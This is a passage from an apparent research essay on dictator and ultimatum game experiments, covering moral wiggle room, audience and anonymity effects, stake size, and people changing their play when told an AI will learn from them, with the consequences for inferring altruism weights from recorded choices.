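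Avoidance of this kind also happens outside the laboratory. Dana and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Gaertner in which a Black caller phoned white liberals and conservatives, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. The liberals were more likely than the conservatives to help if they heard his request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

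Dictators can also avoid pressure by not finding out how their choice affects the other player. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, introduced several kinds of uncertainty about this effect into a dictator game with two options. In one version, the dictator could find out for free or remain ignorant.

Suppose option A pays the dictator $8 and option B pays $5. One option gives the recipient $5 and the other gives $2, with even odds as to which is which, and the dictator can press a button for free to find out. A dictator who would choose B to get the recipient an extra $3 has a reason to press it, while one who would choose A regardless has no use for the information. So if people cared only about payoffs, having to press a button to get the information would not make them less generous.

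Dana, Weber and Kuang found significantly less generosity in the versions with uncertainty. They concluded that many people had been fair in the ordinary version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair to others or to themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the effect of letting people avoid information in a double-blind experiment.

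Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, later pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Lind and colleagues ran an experiment with a design very similar to the original, in which 78% of dictators looked and hiding the information made no significant difference to how many chose selfishly.

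Choices made in ignorance are hard to use as training data. Suppose a dictator doesn't press the button and chooses A, which happens to leave the recipient with $2. A model that assumes the dictator knew this will infer a low altruism weight. A model that treats the ignorance as accidental can't infer anything about the weight, because A and B were equally likely to be better for the recipient. Neither model accounts for dictators who would have chosen B if told the payoffs.

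### Norms that depend on the menu

List suggests that people use the available options to work out what the situation requires of them. In the standard game, an authority figure gives the dictator some money and asks whether they would like to share it. Giving nothing is the most selfish option in that game, but when the dictator can also take money from the other player, giving nothing means turning down a more selfish option. List calls this interpretation speculative, and his experiment can't distinguish it from some others. For example, dictators who are allowed to take money might infer that the whole sum is rightfully theirs.

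The main reply to sceptics about dictator games builds on this idea. People who follow a norm still give up real money to benefit someone else, so their giving is real even though it depends on the situation. List similarly argues that people help an old lady cross the street when circumstances seem to make them responsible for her. It would be a mistake to assume that the amount people give in one situation is the amount they would give in every other.

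A model can represent this with a rating of how appropriate people think each action is, given the other options. The ratings below are made up and run from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The dictator's value for an action is the change in their own money plus twice the rating.

| Action | Rating when taking is impossible | Value | Rating when taking is possible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
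| Take $1 | – | – | −1 | −1 |
| Give nothing | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Give $1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The same dictator now gives $1 from the first menu and nothing from the second. The weight of 2 on appropriateness is the same for both menus, so a learning system could in principle infer it from one menu and apply it to another.

To do so, the system would need not only a record of who gave what, but also the full list of options, including those nobody chose, and information about who had earned the money or had a claim to it. The exit experiments show that it would also need to know what the recipient will find out, and the button experiments show that it would need to know what the dictator knew and could have learned for free.

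The ratings have to come from a source other than the choices the model is supposed to explain, for example from asking other people how appropriate each action would be. Otherwise, the modeller could fit any behaviour by choosing suitable ratings. People may also disagree about the norm. In interviews after the exit experiments, some participants told Dana and colleagues that one ought to keep all $10, so even giving nothing can come from following a norm.

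The agents in the cooking study had none of these inputs, and "Keep or Donate" gave them no way to take from their partner. If the researchers added a take option, the agent trained on Latino participants would still place a weight of 0.27 on its partner having money. Considering only one step at a time, it should take the partner's last unit whenever that cuts its own risk of running out by more than 13.5 percentage points. The traces from the 300 players all end with an onion in the player's own pot or on the bridge, so they don't show whether people would do the same.

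## How being observed changes giving

In the exit experiments described above, far fewer dictators paid to leave when the recipient would never learn that somebody had made a choice. People other than the recipient can also observe dictators. In most dictator games the experimenter can find out who gave what, other participants may be watching, and some researchers have tested the effect of showing pictures of eyes. Different observers have quite different effects, although Levitt and List's model combines them all into one variable, scrutiny.

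### The experimenter

Early experiments kept players anonymous only to one another. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, pointed out that the experimenter still knew what each person had done. Players might give to avoid looking greedy, or because they hoped to be invited to the next experiment. The team therefore designed a double-blind dictator game, in which nobody else could know the dictator's choice.

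Each session had 15 people in the dictators' room, one of whom was a paid monitor. The other 14 each took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained 20 blank slips. Dictators pocketed ten pieces of paper, in any mixture of bills and slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so every returned envelope felt the same. Because two envelopes had never held any money, a recipient who found only blank slips could not be sure that a dictator had kept all the money.

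Two-thirds of the 36 dictators in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment gave nothing, and only two gave half. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) reports that the average gift was 9.2% of the money, compared with 24% in an earlier experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that dictators give mainly because of what others might think of them.

The groups in that comparison differed in more than whether the experimenter knew what they gave. The double-blind dictators also handled cash instead of filling in a form, and they listened to a long explanation of why nobody could ever find out what they did. Some may have inferred that the experimenter expected them to keep the money.

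EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes a second study, from 1996, in which Hoffman, McCabe and Smith changed the procedure in stages. They first dropped the monitor and the envelopes without money, then let the experimenters see each choice, and finally had dictators write their choice on a form and collect their money from the experimenter. Gifts tended to rise as anonymity weakened, but most of the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

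Two other teams tested more directly whether dictators give more when the experimenter knows their choices, and found no effect. In *Dictator game giving*, Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) had some dictators leave cash in identical small boxes and drop the boxes in a common bin, while the monitor could see what other dictators chose. The anonymous group gave slightly more than the observed group, although the anonymity theory predicts that it would give less. But 56% of the observed dictators gave nothing, so giving had less room to fall than in Forsythe's experiment. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions explains much of the variation between laboratories.

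Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, made the same change to anonymity in three of the most commonly used games and found no significant effect in any of them. This counts against the idea that people generally give mostly because the experimenter will know what they gave, though it doesn't prove that anonymity has no effect.

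Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, suspected that the usual double-blind procedure doesn't provide enough anonymity. They used the randomised response technique, which uses chance to hide individual choices. In a made-up example, 90 dictators each roll a die in private. Those who roll a 1 or 2 must give half, those who roll a 3 or 4 must give nothing, and those who roll a 5 or 6 decide for themselves. An empty envelope therefore doesn't show whether the person chose to give nothing. The experimenter can still estimate how many chose to give, because about 30 envelopes should contain money from people who had to give. If 36 contain money, roughly six of the 30 people who could decide for themselves gave.

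In two experiments with a total of 290 participants, the technique reduced giving to negligible amounts compared with the standard double-blind condition. Franzen and Pointner conclude that people follow egoistic motives closely once anonymity is convincing. But anonymity may not be the only reason for the drop. In the die version, some dictators are told to give nothing, which could suggest to the rest that giving nothing is acceptable. And if some of those told to give keep the money anyway, the estimate of voluntary giving will be too low.

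### The recipient

Even a dictator whom nobody can identify may dislike the thought of a recipient realising that somebody kept everything. Koch and Normann tested this by posting the gifts to people picked at random from UK phone directories. In one version the letter included the experiment's instructions, while in the other it contained only the coins, so those recipients did not know that there had been £10 to divide or that they were part of an experiment. Dictators had full double-blind protection in both versions.

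Informed recipients received 10.3% of the money on average, and uninformed recipients received 9.4%. Of the 36 dictators in each group, 15 gave something to informed recipients and 13 gave something to uninformed ones. Koch and Normann take this as evidence that people who still give under complete anonymity do so for internal reasons, which could include concern for the recipient, the pleasure of giving or the avoidance of guilt. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of givers runs from 17 percentage points fewer with informed recipients to 28 points more.

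Wang and Camerer (2024), in *Allocators are more prosocial when affected agents can visually eavesdrop*, tested how people divide money when a recipient can watch them decide. Participants chose between possible divisions and had to click on a box on a screen to see each amount. In the observed condition, one of the people whose payment was at stake followed the clicks through live screen-sharing. The observer could see which amounts the participant looked up, but not which option the participant picked.

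The 66 unobserved participants made the selfish choice 74.2% of the time, and the 62 observed participants did so 62.0% of the time. In the two-person games, observed participants spent 1.25 times as long looking at the other person's payoffs as at their own, compared with 0.97 times for unobserved participants. Economists with whom Wang and Camerer discussed the design had typically predicted that observed participants would avoid looking at the observer's payoffs. That prediction fits the button experiments, in which many dictators preferred not to know how their choice affected the other player.

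Their model shows why it is hard to infer an altruism weight from such choices. Take a choice between 400 units for each person and a split of 300 for the chooser and 600 for the observer. The second option gives the chooser 100 less and the observer 200 more, so someone with an altruism weight above one half will pick it. But a chooser with a weight of zero may pick it too. By looking up the 600, the chooser has raised the observer's hopes, and may feel guilty about disappointing them. If the chooser would give up more than half a unit to avoid the guilt from each unit of disappointment, they will also pick the second option.

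The order of play complicates the result. Participants in the observed condition took turns choosing and observing. Those who chose first, before watching anyone, chose selfishly 73.1% of the time, not significantly different from 75.8% in the unobserved condition. In their second block of choices, after a block as observers, they chose selfishly 51.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% in the unobserved condition. Wang and Camerer call this suggestive evidence that watching others changes people's later choices. This leaves unclear how much being watched changes choices by itself.

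### Other people

When an observer's payment depends on the choice, the person choosing may feel guilt or sympathy as well as a wish to look good. *Purely hedonic image concerns and audience size* (Manna and Stringhi, 2025) avoided this by using observers with nothing at stake. At Bocconi University in Milan, 236 students chose between sharing €10 equally with a charity and keeping €9 of it. They made this choice five times, with a different charity each time. In some sessions, either two or seven other students saw every choice next to a code number. These observers received a fixed €7 and never learned which student each code belonged to.

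Participants shared equally 52.4% of the time with an audience and 42.2% without one, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.048). Seven observers raised sharing by 13 percentage points and two raised it by 5.9, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Women shared more than men overall, and the audience sessions happened to include more men, so the raw comparison may understate the audience's effect.

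This difference can reverse what a learning system infers. With the maximum entropy method from the cooking study, the inferred reward for sharing is 0.31 lower than the reward for keeping when choices are private, and 0.10 higher when they are observed. An agent that always picks the action with the higher reward would keep the €9 if it learned from the students who chose in private, and share it equally if it learned from those who were observed.

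An audience doesn't always make people more generous. Manna and Stringhi cite two studies in which economics students behaved less prosocially when fellow students could see their choices. They suggest that the students may have wanted to appear smart, or to behave as their textbooks predicted.

Hoffman and colleagues mention the church collection plate as an example of giving in public. In a field experiment in 30 Dutch churches, published in 2005, Soetevent tested whether being seen changes how much people give. For several months, each collection used either closed bags or open baskets, chosen at random, and the open baskets let people see what their neighbours gave. Most services had two collections, the first for the church and the second for an outside cause. Open baskets initially raised the second collection by about 10% but had no effect on the first, and the increase faded over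 the course of the experiment.

The effect of being observed fades, which matters when interpreting recorded play because a one-off game can capture only people's first reaction to an audience. Someone who gives in front of the same neighbours every Sunday may get used to them, or may always have given what they expect.

People can also avoid being seen. Wang and Camerer describe how Andreoni and colleagues studied shoppers at a store where the Salvation Army was collecting at Christmas. About a third avoided the collector, walking an average of 70 extra feet to use another door. In a similar study in Alaska, people stopped making the detour when the temperature fell below 0°F. A recording made at the collector's door would leave out the shoppers who used the other door, so it would overstate how willing shoppers in general are to give when asked.

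### Pictures of eyes

In 2005, Haley and Fessler reported that players in the dictator game gave more when a computer screen displayed stylised eyes. Nettle and colleagues (2013) explain that this attracted so much interest because the eyes weren't realistic and participants had been told they were anonymous, which suggested that people respond automatically to anything resembling a gaze. If so, details as small as a face in the corner of a screen could distort recorded play.

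The finding that artificial eyes make people more generous has not held up well in economic games. Northover and colleagues ran two meta-analyses in 2017. One covered the amount given, in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. The other covered the proportion of people who gave anything, in 27 studies. Neither found that artificial eyes or similar cues made a difference. Northover writes in *Can images watching eyes increase generosity* that the analyses aren't conclusive but do warrant scepticism. *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018) reports no effect in the field either.

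Defenders of the watching eyes effect reply that it may depend on circumstances. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, accepts that it looks fragile and short-lived in economic games, but objects that Northover and colleagues left out studies from settings where it might be real. Wang and Camerer point to evidence that the effect appears when people see the eyes for less than a minute and disappears after several minutes.

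Images of eyes may also discourage bad behaviour more than they encourage generosity. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, found a 35% reduction in antisocial behaviour. For someone recording dictator games, though, which real people will see the choices probably matters much more than a picture on the screen.

### People who don't know they are in an experiment

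Even a double-blind dictator knows that researchers will study the results. The only way to remove this knowledge is to run the game without telling the participants. Winking and Mizer did so in 2013 at bus stops in Las Vegas. According to the blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, one assistant stood near the stop, busy with a phone call. Another, claiming to be late for a ride to the airport, offered $20 in casino chips to someone waiting alone. The chips made the story plausible because they are worthless outside Las Vegas, as AcaWiki's *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* notes. The person at the bus stop could then share the chips with the assistant on the phone.

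Winking and Mizer found no altruistic giving in an unannounced dictator game. They also ran an announced version with the same kind of participants and the same chips, so they could compare the two settings without switching to students or cash.

However, the street differs from the laboratory in more than how closely people are watched. In a comment at Decision Science News, Guido Biele argues that a laboratory dictator game makes it much more explicit that the money could be shared, because the recipient is introduced as someone who also turned up for the experiment. At the bus stop, the other person was either not introduced or was a random stranger. Someone who keeps a gift of money there may never have thought of dividing it, and has less reason to feel that the stranger has any claim to it.

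The bus stop also had observers. The potential recipient was standing nearby, and the person who handed over the chips was there at least briefly. If being watched were enough to make people generous, their presence should have had some effect.

People don't always act selfishly when they don't know they are in an experiment. Stoop (2012), in *From the lab to the field*, also tested people who didn't know, using a dictator game with envelopes, and found "a large degree of pro-social behavior". Together, the two studies suggest that how people interpret the situation affects their giving at least as much as whether they know about the research.

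### Which level of scrutiny should training data come from?

Hoffman and colleagues thought that double-blind giving came close to measuring a pure preference for fairness. On this view, a developer who wants to know how much people care about recipients should learn only from private choices, because anything extra that people give in public serves to make others think well of them. An agent that copied the public amount would keep giving the extra even when nobody was watching.

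But in daily life, other people can often find out what we do. Hoffman and colleagues give an example themselves. The ethnologist Diamond Jenness, who joined an Arctic expedition in 1913, saw twenty or more fox skins, worth about a year's earnings, hanging unguarded outside some empty cabins. The skins were safe because the population was so small that everyone knew who was living where. A researcher who measured honesty there by making people untraceable might have predicted thefts that didn't happen.

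Private choices aren't necessarily more sincere than observed ones. Someone who believes in giving to charity may forget or put it off when alone, and be glad of a friend who notices. Their observed choice is then closer to what they think is right. But this is a reason to trust observed choices only if the audience wants the right thing. The economics students gave less in front of their classmates, and few people would say that this audience brought out their better values.

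A forecast should use data from people who were observed in roughly the same way as the people it covers will be. Choosing an agent's goals is harder, because a developer also has to decide whether the agent should reproduce what people do for their reputation. Recording the same choice with and without an audience at least makes that decision explicit. In Manna and Stringhi's data, a model with a separate term for the audience would assign −0.31 to sharing in private and add 0.41 when others are watching. The developer could then keep or drop the audience term.

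The second number may not apply to other tasks, though. *Private and public spheres and prosociality*, a working paper, presents a model in which making more of a person's behaviour visible can increase prosocial behaviour in one activity and crowd it out in another. People may also behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from their choices, a condition that none of these experiments included.

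Even the simple version of this correction can't be applied to the cooking-game recordings. All 300 players had the same audience, so we can't tell how much of the learned value for helping depended on that audience.

The least controlled comparison is between Forsythe's 24% and Hoffman's 9.2%. Taken at face value, that gap would mean that about 60% of the usual gift depends on the experimenter being able to see it. The more direct tests found no reliable effect. Live observers changed about one choice in ten at Bocconi and one in eight in Wang and Camerer's experiment, while the open baskets temporarily raised one of two collections by 10%. These results don't give a developer a standard factor for reducing an altruism weight measured under observation.

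The percentage-point change an audience produces depends on how many people share in private, so a figure from one game can't be applied directly to another. An audience effect of 0.41 on the maximum entropy model's scale raises sharing from 42% to 52%, but from 5% to only about 7%. A developer would have to measure the effect in the game that supplies the training data.

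## How the size of the stakes changes giving

Stakes are the other variable in Levitt and List's model that an experimenter can easily change, and many people suspect that generosity with £10 is a poor guide to generosity with £10,000. Studies of stakes compare imaginary money with real money, small sums with large ones, or money with time or effort. One comparison can't substitute for another, because someone might split an imaginary £10 exactly as they would split a real £10 and still treat £1,000 quite differently.

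### Imaginary and real money

Economists usually pay participants because they worry that people with nothing to lose will answer carelessly or say whatever makes them look good. *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments* (Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks, 2005) cites an experiment by Sefton in which the average gift fell by about half when dictators divided a real $5 instead of imaginary money. But *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) compared a real £1 with an imaginary £1 among 1,195 people and found no difference in the average gift, although the imaginary gifts varied less. A pound may be too little to affect how much people give.

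In the ultimatum game, imaginary money seems to affect responders more than proposers. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2017) describes an experiment by Cameron in Indonesia with stakes of up to $100. Proposers offered about the same whether or not the money was real, but responders were less likely to accept low offers when it was imaginary, perhaps because refusing it cost them nothing.

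Some of the largest increases in stakes are hard to interpret because nobody had to part with any money. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* reports a questionnaire study in which the largest sum was 10,000 times the smallest. The shares people offered fell as the sums grew, but stayed far from what selfish players would choose.

### Small and large sums

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 comparisons between smaller and larger sums, with 3,233 participants, all using real money that participants had not earned. Dictators gave a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher (d = 0.145, 95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.269). Proposers' offers in the ultimatum game hardly changed (d = 0.017, −0.101 to 0.135), perhaps because proposers also lose more from a refusal when the stakes are higher. The difference between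 the two games could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

An effect of 0.145 standard deviations is small. In Carpenter and colleagues' dictator games, where one standard deviation was about 23% of the stake, it would be roughly 3 percentage points.

However, most of the dictator experiments didn't raise the stakes by much. The median study compared two sums that differed by a factor of 4.5, and its higher stake was $20. The effect tended to be larger in studies with a bigger difference, and Larney and colleagues fitted a line to this pattern:

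d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(higher stake / lower stake)

The line predicts a moderate effect of 0.44 for a hundredfold increase, and reaches 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, at an increase of about 3,000 times. Only two of the dictator comparisons went as far as a hundredfold, both from one experiment in Bangladesh with 45 people in each comparison. The effect was 1.10 when dictators gave money and −0.10 when the experimenters described the same decision as taking. A forecast for large stakes that depends on these two results isn't very reliable.

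Carpenter and colleagues' own experiment shows why small studies have caused confusion. They had 40 dictators at Middlebury College divide either $10 or $100, and concluded that stakes have no effect. The average gift was 33% of the $10 and 25% of the $100, but with about 20 people in each group, a difference that large can easily happen by chance. One dictator gave away the whole $10, and without that person the first average would be about 29%.

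List and Cherry (2008), in *Examining the Role of Fairness in High Stakes Allocation Decisions*, had nearly 200 dictators divide as much as $100 each. Other economists disagree about whether higher stakes reduced giving in this study. Carpenter and colleagues report no significant effect and note that the experiment didn't assign people to stakes at random, while Hopp's *High Incentives without High Cost* lists it among the studies that found less giving. The study's result on fairness is clearer. When dictators could reasonably believe that a low offer was fair, only 8–12% gave anything, a much bigger change from the usual pattern than any tenfold increase in stakes has produced.

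Two larger experiments reached opposite conclusions. In an online experiment in 2020, Hopp had 708 German adults with household incomes below €2,000 a month divide €10 or €100 with a stranger on a similar income. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues asked 516 Spanish students what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000 (about a month's pay for a young person in Spain).

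| Experiment | Recipient | Share of 5 or 10 | Share of 100 | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues ($) | Fellow student | 33% | 25% | – |
| Hopp (€) | Stranger on a similar income | 40% | 40% | – |
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues (€) | Charity | 48% | 26% | 22% |

Several factors complicate the Spanish results. Students didn't know their chance of winning, so they were promising money they might never receive. In addition, the €100 group took part online during the first week of a Covid lockdown and couldn't choose the charity.

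Still, the two studies may be compatible. At every stake, about 10% of the Spanish students gave exactly half, but the proportion who gave more than half fell from 37% at €5 to 4% at €1,000. Adjusted for age and gender, the proportion who gave everything was 30 percentage points lower at €1,000 than at €5. If those people had given a fifth instead, the average would have fallen by 24 points, nearly all of the actual fall of 26. In Hopp's experiment, only about 5% gave more than half, so higher stakes could not have reduced such giving by much, and 42% split the money equally, which is a rule people can follow with any sum.

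There is less evidence on the other two games. Larney and colleagues cite one study in which higher stakes did not change contributions in a public goods game, and another in which they reduced the amounts sent in a trust game.

### Refusing a large sum

Responders in the ultimatum game react to stakes much more strongly than proposers do. This was hard to establish because proposers seldom make very low offers, so responders rarely face an offer they might refuse. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) encouraged low offers in eight Indian villages by explaining to proposers why such offers could make sense. The stakes ranged from 20 rupees, about 1.6 hours' pay, to 20,000 rupees.

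Karagözoğlu and Urhan report the rejection rates below, which are for players who had received no other money beforehand. The third column is calculated for a typical low offer.

| Stake (rupees) | Hours of pay | Cost of refusing a 20% offer (rupees) | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 4 | 46% |
| 200 | 16 | 40 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 160 | 400 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 0% |

Responders refused one of the 24 offers at the highest stake, according to the blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). They refused more than a quarter of the offers at the second-highest stake, which was about a month's income.

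Slonim and Roth found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment in Slovakia, where refusals fell from 17.1% to 8.8% as the stakes rose from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages. So a bargaining agent that learned from $10 games to refuse unfair offers could turn down a fifth of a very large sum, which hardly any human responder would do.

### Ten thousand dollars and more

The strongest evidence that people remain generous with large sums comes from outside the standard games. Dwyer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity.

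The first figure overstates how selfless participants were. In TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024), Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the study, explains that it covers anything from a donation to taking friends out for dinner. Big Think reports that participants had to spend all the money within three months and couldn't save or invest it. Their only alternative to spending on others was to spend on themselves in that time, whereas people in a dictator game can save what they keep. Participants had also volunteered through TED's social media channels, and they reported their own spending.

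The charitable donations are harder to explain away. They were about 17% of the gift, well above the 2–4% of income that TED's Chris Anderson suggests people usually give. Dunn thinks people gave more partly because the money was itself a gift.

The researchers also told half the participants to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. They had predicted that the public group would be more generous, but spending on others was similar in both. According to Big Think, the figures for charity alone were 23% in the public group and 15% in the private one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With 100 people in each group, the study can't rule out a real effect of publicity on donations. Even the private group knew the researchers would see what they had bought.

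The $10,000 was about 10% of a year's income for participants in the richer countries and 125% for those in the poorer ones, yet the two groups spent similar shares on others. Participants in the richer countries gave more to charity. The countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, but it is evidence against the idea that generosity vanishes once the money matters. The study can't show whether people would have given away a larger share of $100, because nobody received that amount.

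The British television game show *Golden Balls* offered even larger sums, with jackpots averaging over $20,000. In the final round, two contestants secretly choose to split or steal the jackpot. If both split, they share it. If one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found surprisingly high cooperation, which they attribute to sums that "look tiny in their current context". *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports that cooperation fell as jackpots rose through the lower half of the range, then levelled off. The contestants had a large television audience as well as large stakes.

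### Time instead of money

People often help by giving time, which they may treat differently from money. In *Sharing with a stranger*, Leder, Pastukhov and Schütz (2020) had 371 people play one dictator game with money and another with time, and measured how much each person valued their own time. Participants were more generous with time than with money.

If that holds generally, a weight learned from one kind of sacrifice will be wrong for the other. Players in the cooking game gave up time and points to help, but no money. An agent that applies the weight learned from that game to donations could therefore be more generous with money than the players would be.

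### Why a fixed weight can't follow the stakes

The simple altruism-weight model from the first section is scale invariant. If an outcome's value is one's own money plus w times the other person's, multiplying every sum by 100 multiplies every value by 100, so the best option doesn't change.

Take a person who can give either half or a fifth of a prize, with a w of 1.2:

| Prize | Value of giving half | Value of giving a fifth |
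|---|---|---|
| €5 | 2.50 + 1.2 × 2.50 = 5.50 | 4 + 1.2 × 1 = 5.20 |
| €1,000 | 500 + 1.2 × 500 = 1,100 | 800 + 1.2 × 200 = 1,040 |

Whether the stake is €5 or €1,000, giving half is the best choice for any w above 1, and giving a fifth is the best choice for any w below 1. So no fixed w describes somebody who gives half of €5 and a fifth of €1,000.

Some models with curved utility have the same limit. Suppose the value is ln(money kept) + w × ln(money given). The best gift is then a share w/(1 + w) of the prize, however large the prize is. To match the averages in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' experiment, w would have to be 0.92 at €5, 0.35 at €100 and 0.28 at €1,000.

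The standard model of inequality aversion predicts that the size of the stake doesn't affect whether a responder refuses a given percentage of it, but in the Indian villages the stake had a large effect. A responder who is offered 20% of a stake v gets 0.2v and falls 0.6v behind the proposer. If each rupee of that gap feels as bad as losing α rupees, accepting is worth v(0.2 − 0.6α), so the responder should refuse whenever α is above one third, whatever the size of v.

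Adding randomness causes a different error. In the maximum entropy method used for the cooking game, the odds of a choice depend on the difference in reward. In Hopp's experiment, 40% of dictators with €10 gave exactly half. Treating this as a choice between half and any other amount gives a reward difference of −0.41. If rewards are proportional to euros, the difference at €100 is −4.1, and the model predicts that under 2% will give half, but 45% did. Measuring rewards as shares of the stake would fix this prediction but rule out the fall that Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed.

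Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest letting the inequality-aversion parameters change with the stake. Another option is to cap the value of fairness, as Rabin does. If refusing an insulting offer is worth at most 300 rupees to a responder, they will give up 4 or 40 rupees to do it, but not 400 or 4,000. Either way, the developer needs recordings of the same decision at several stakes to estimate the extra parameter, and the cooking game has only one stake.

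### Decisions beyond the tested range

Real-money dictator experiments mostly use sums of up to about $100, though a few use as much as €1,000 or several months' wages. The $10,000 study and the game shows involve larger sums, but they don't measure an altruism weight. An AI agent that helps to divide a hospital's budget could allocate millions in a single decision, far more than the sums in this evidence. It would also allocate things other than money, such as shorter waits for surgery.

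An AI agent also usually spends somebody else's money, so it gives up nothing when it donates £3, unlike a player who gives away £3 in a dictator game. Respondents in *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) are in a position closer to the agent's, because they act as impartial spectators who decide a real person's monthly earnings, from $500 to $5,700.

When an agent makes many small decisions, the total it gives can depend on whether it considers them separately or together. An agent that copied the Spanish students would give away about €480 of €1,000 if it treated the money as 200 separate choices of €5 each, but only about €220 if it treated it as one sum. Each student made only one such choice, so their data don't show which total they would have wanted.

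## How people play when they know an AI will learn from them

In the experiments on audiences and stakes, a choice affected only the people in that game. When players know that an AI will learn from them, each choice may also affect people the AI deals with later. Two research groups have studied whether this changes how people play. One found that responders in the ultimatum game refused more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI. The other found that dictators were more selfish when they supplied only part of an AI's training data than when they supplied all of it.

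### Refusing offers to teach a machine

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play the responder online in 24 rounds of a $10 ultimatum game. Offers ranged from $1 to $6. Half came from a proposer labelled as another participant and half from one labelled as an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how people responded.

The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, and that they would meet this AI in a follow-up session. In each round, these participants also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 played the same rounds with no mention of training.

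The training group refused more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group (p = 0.01), but the two groups refused about the same share of offers from $4 to $6. The gap for unfair offers is about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

People could have refused these offers for their own later benefit, since a fairer AI would make them better offers in the follow-up session. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told 107 people that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group still refused more unfair offers than the 101 people in a new control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Another 127 people, who expected to meet their own AI, refused about as many as the 107 did.

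Refusing unfair offers cost participants very little in these experiments. They received 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, or about 0.6 of a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them more. The Indian villagers accepted nearly every low offer at the highest stakes, which is some evidence for this. Participants training an AI for others may also have hoped that others would return the favour.

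### The change outlasts the training

Treiman, Ho and Kool reported five ultimatum-game experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again played to make the AI fairer, whether or not they could benefit. Some of the designs closely match those from 2023, so the two papers shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

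Only the training groups saw the webcam, which may have affected their play by making them feel watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam picture. Pictures of eyes have little effect in economic games, so the webcam was probably never the main cause. But people in the training groups still knew that their choices would be put to further use, and the researchers can't remove that knowledge without removing the training condition itself.

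Participants came back two or three days later. The researchers told them that their responses would no longer train an AI, and they played again. Those who had trained one in the first session kept playing in the new way. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behavior had become a habit.

That is a lot to attribute to a first session of about five minutes. Someone who had decided to refuse anything below $4 might have thought it was still a good rule, or wanted to be consistent. Either way, a developer can't measure how people normally play by telling the same people that training is over.

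### What the machine would learn from a refusal

Whether refusals make the AI fairer depends on how it learns, which Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants. Suppose an AI proposer splitting $10 learns to make as much money as it can, and people accept 80% of $2 offers and 95% of $4 offers. Offering $2 earns the AI an average of 0.8 × $8 = $6.40, and offering $4 earns 0.95 × $6 = $5.70, so it will offer $2. If people instead accept only 70% of $2 offers, offering $2 earns an average of $5.60 and the AI will switch to $4. A smaller rise in refusals would cost the responders money without improving the offers.

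An AI that infers an altruism weight, w, from the refusals would learn spite, even if people refused low offers to teach it fairness. In the simple model, accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 + 8w to the responder, and refusing is worth nothing. A refusal therefore implies that w is below −0.25, which means that the responder would pay to make the proposer poorer.

### Is the change deliberate?

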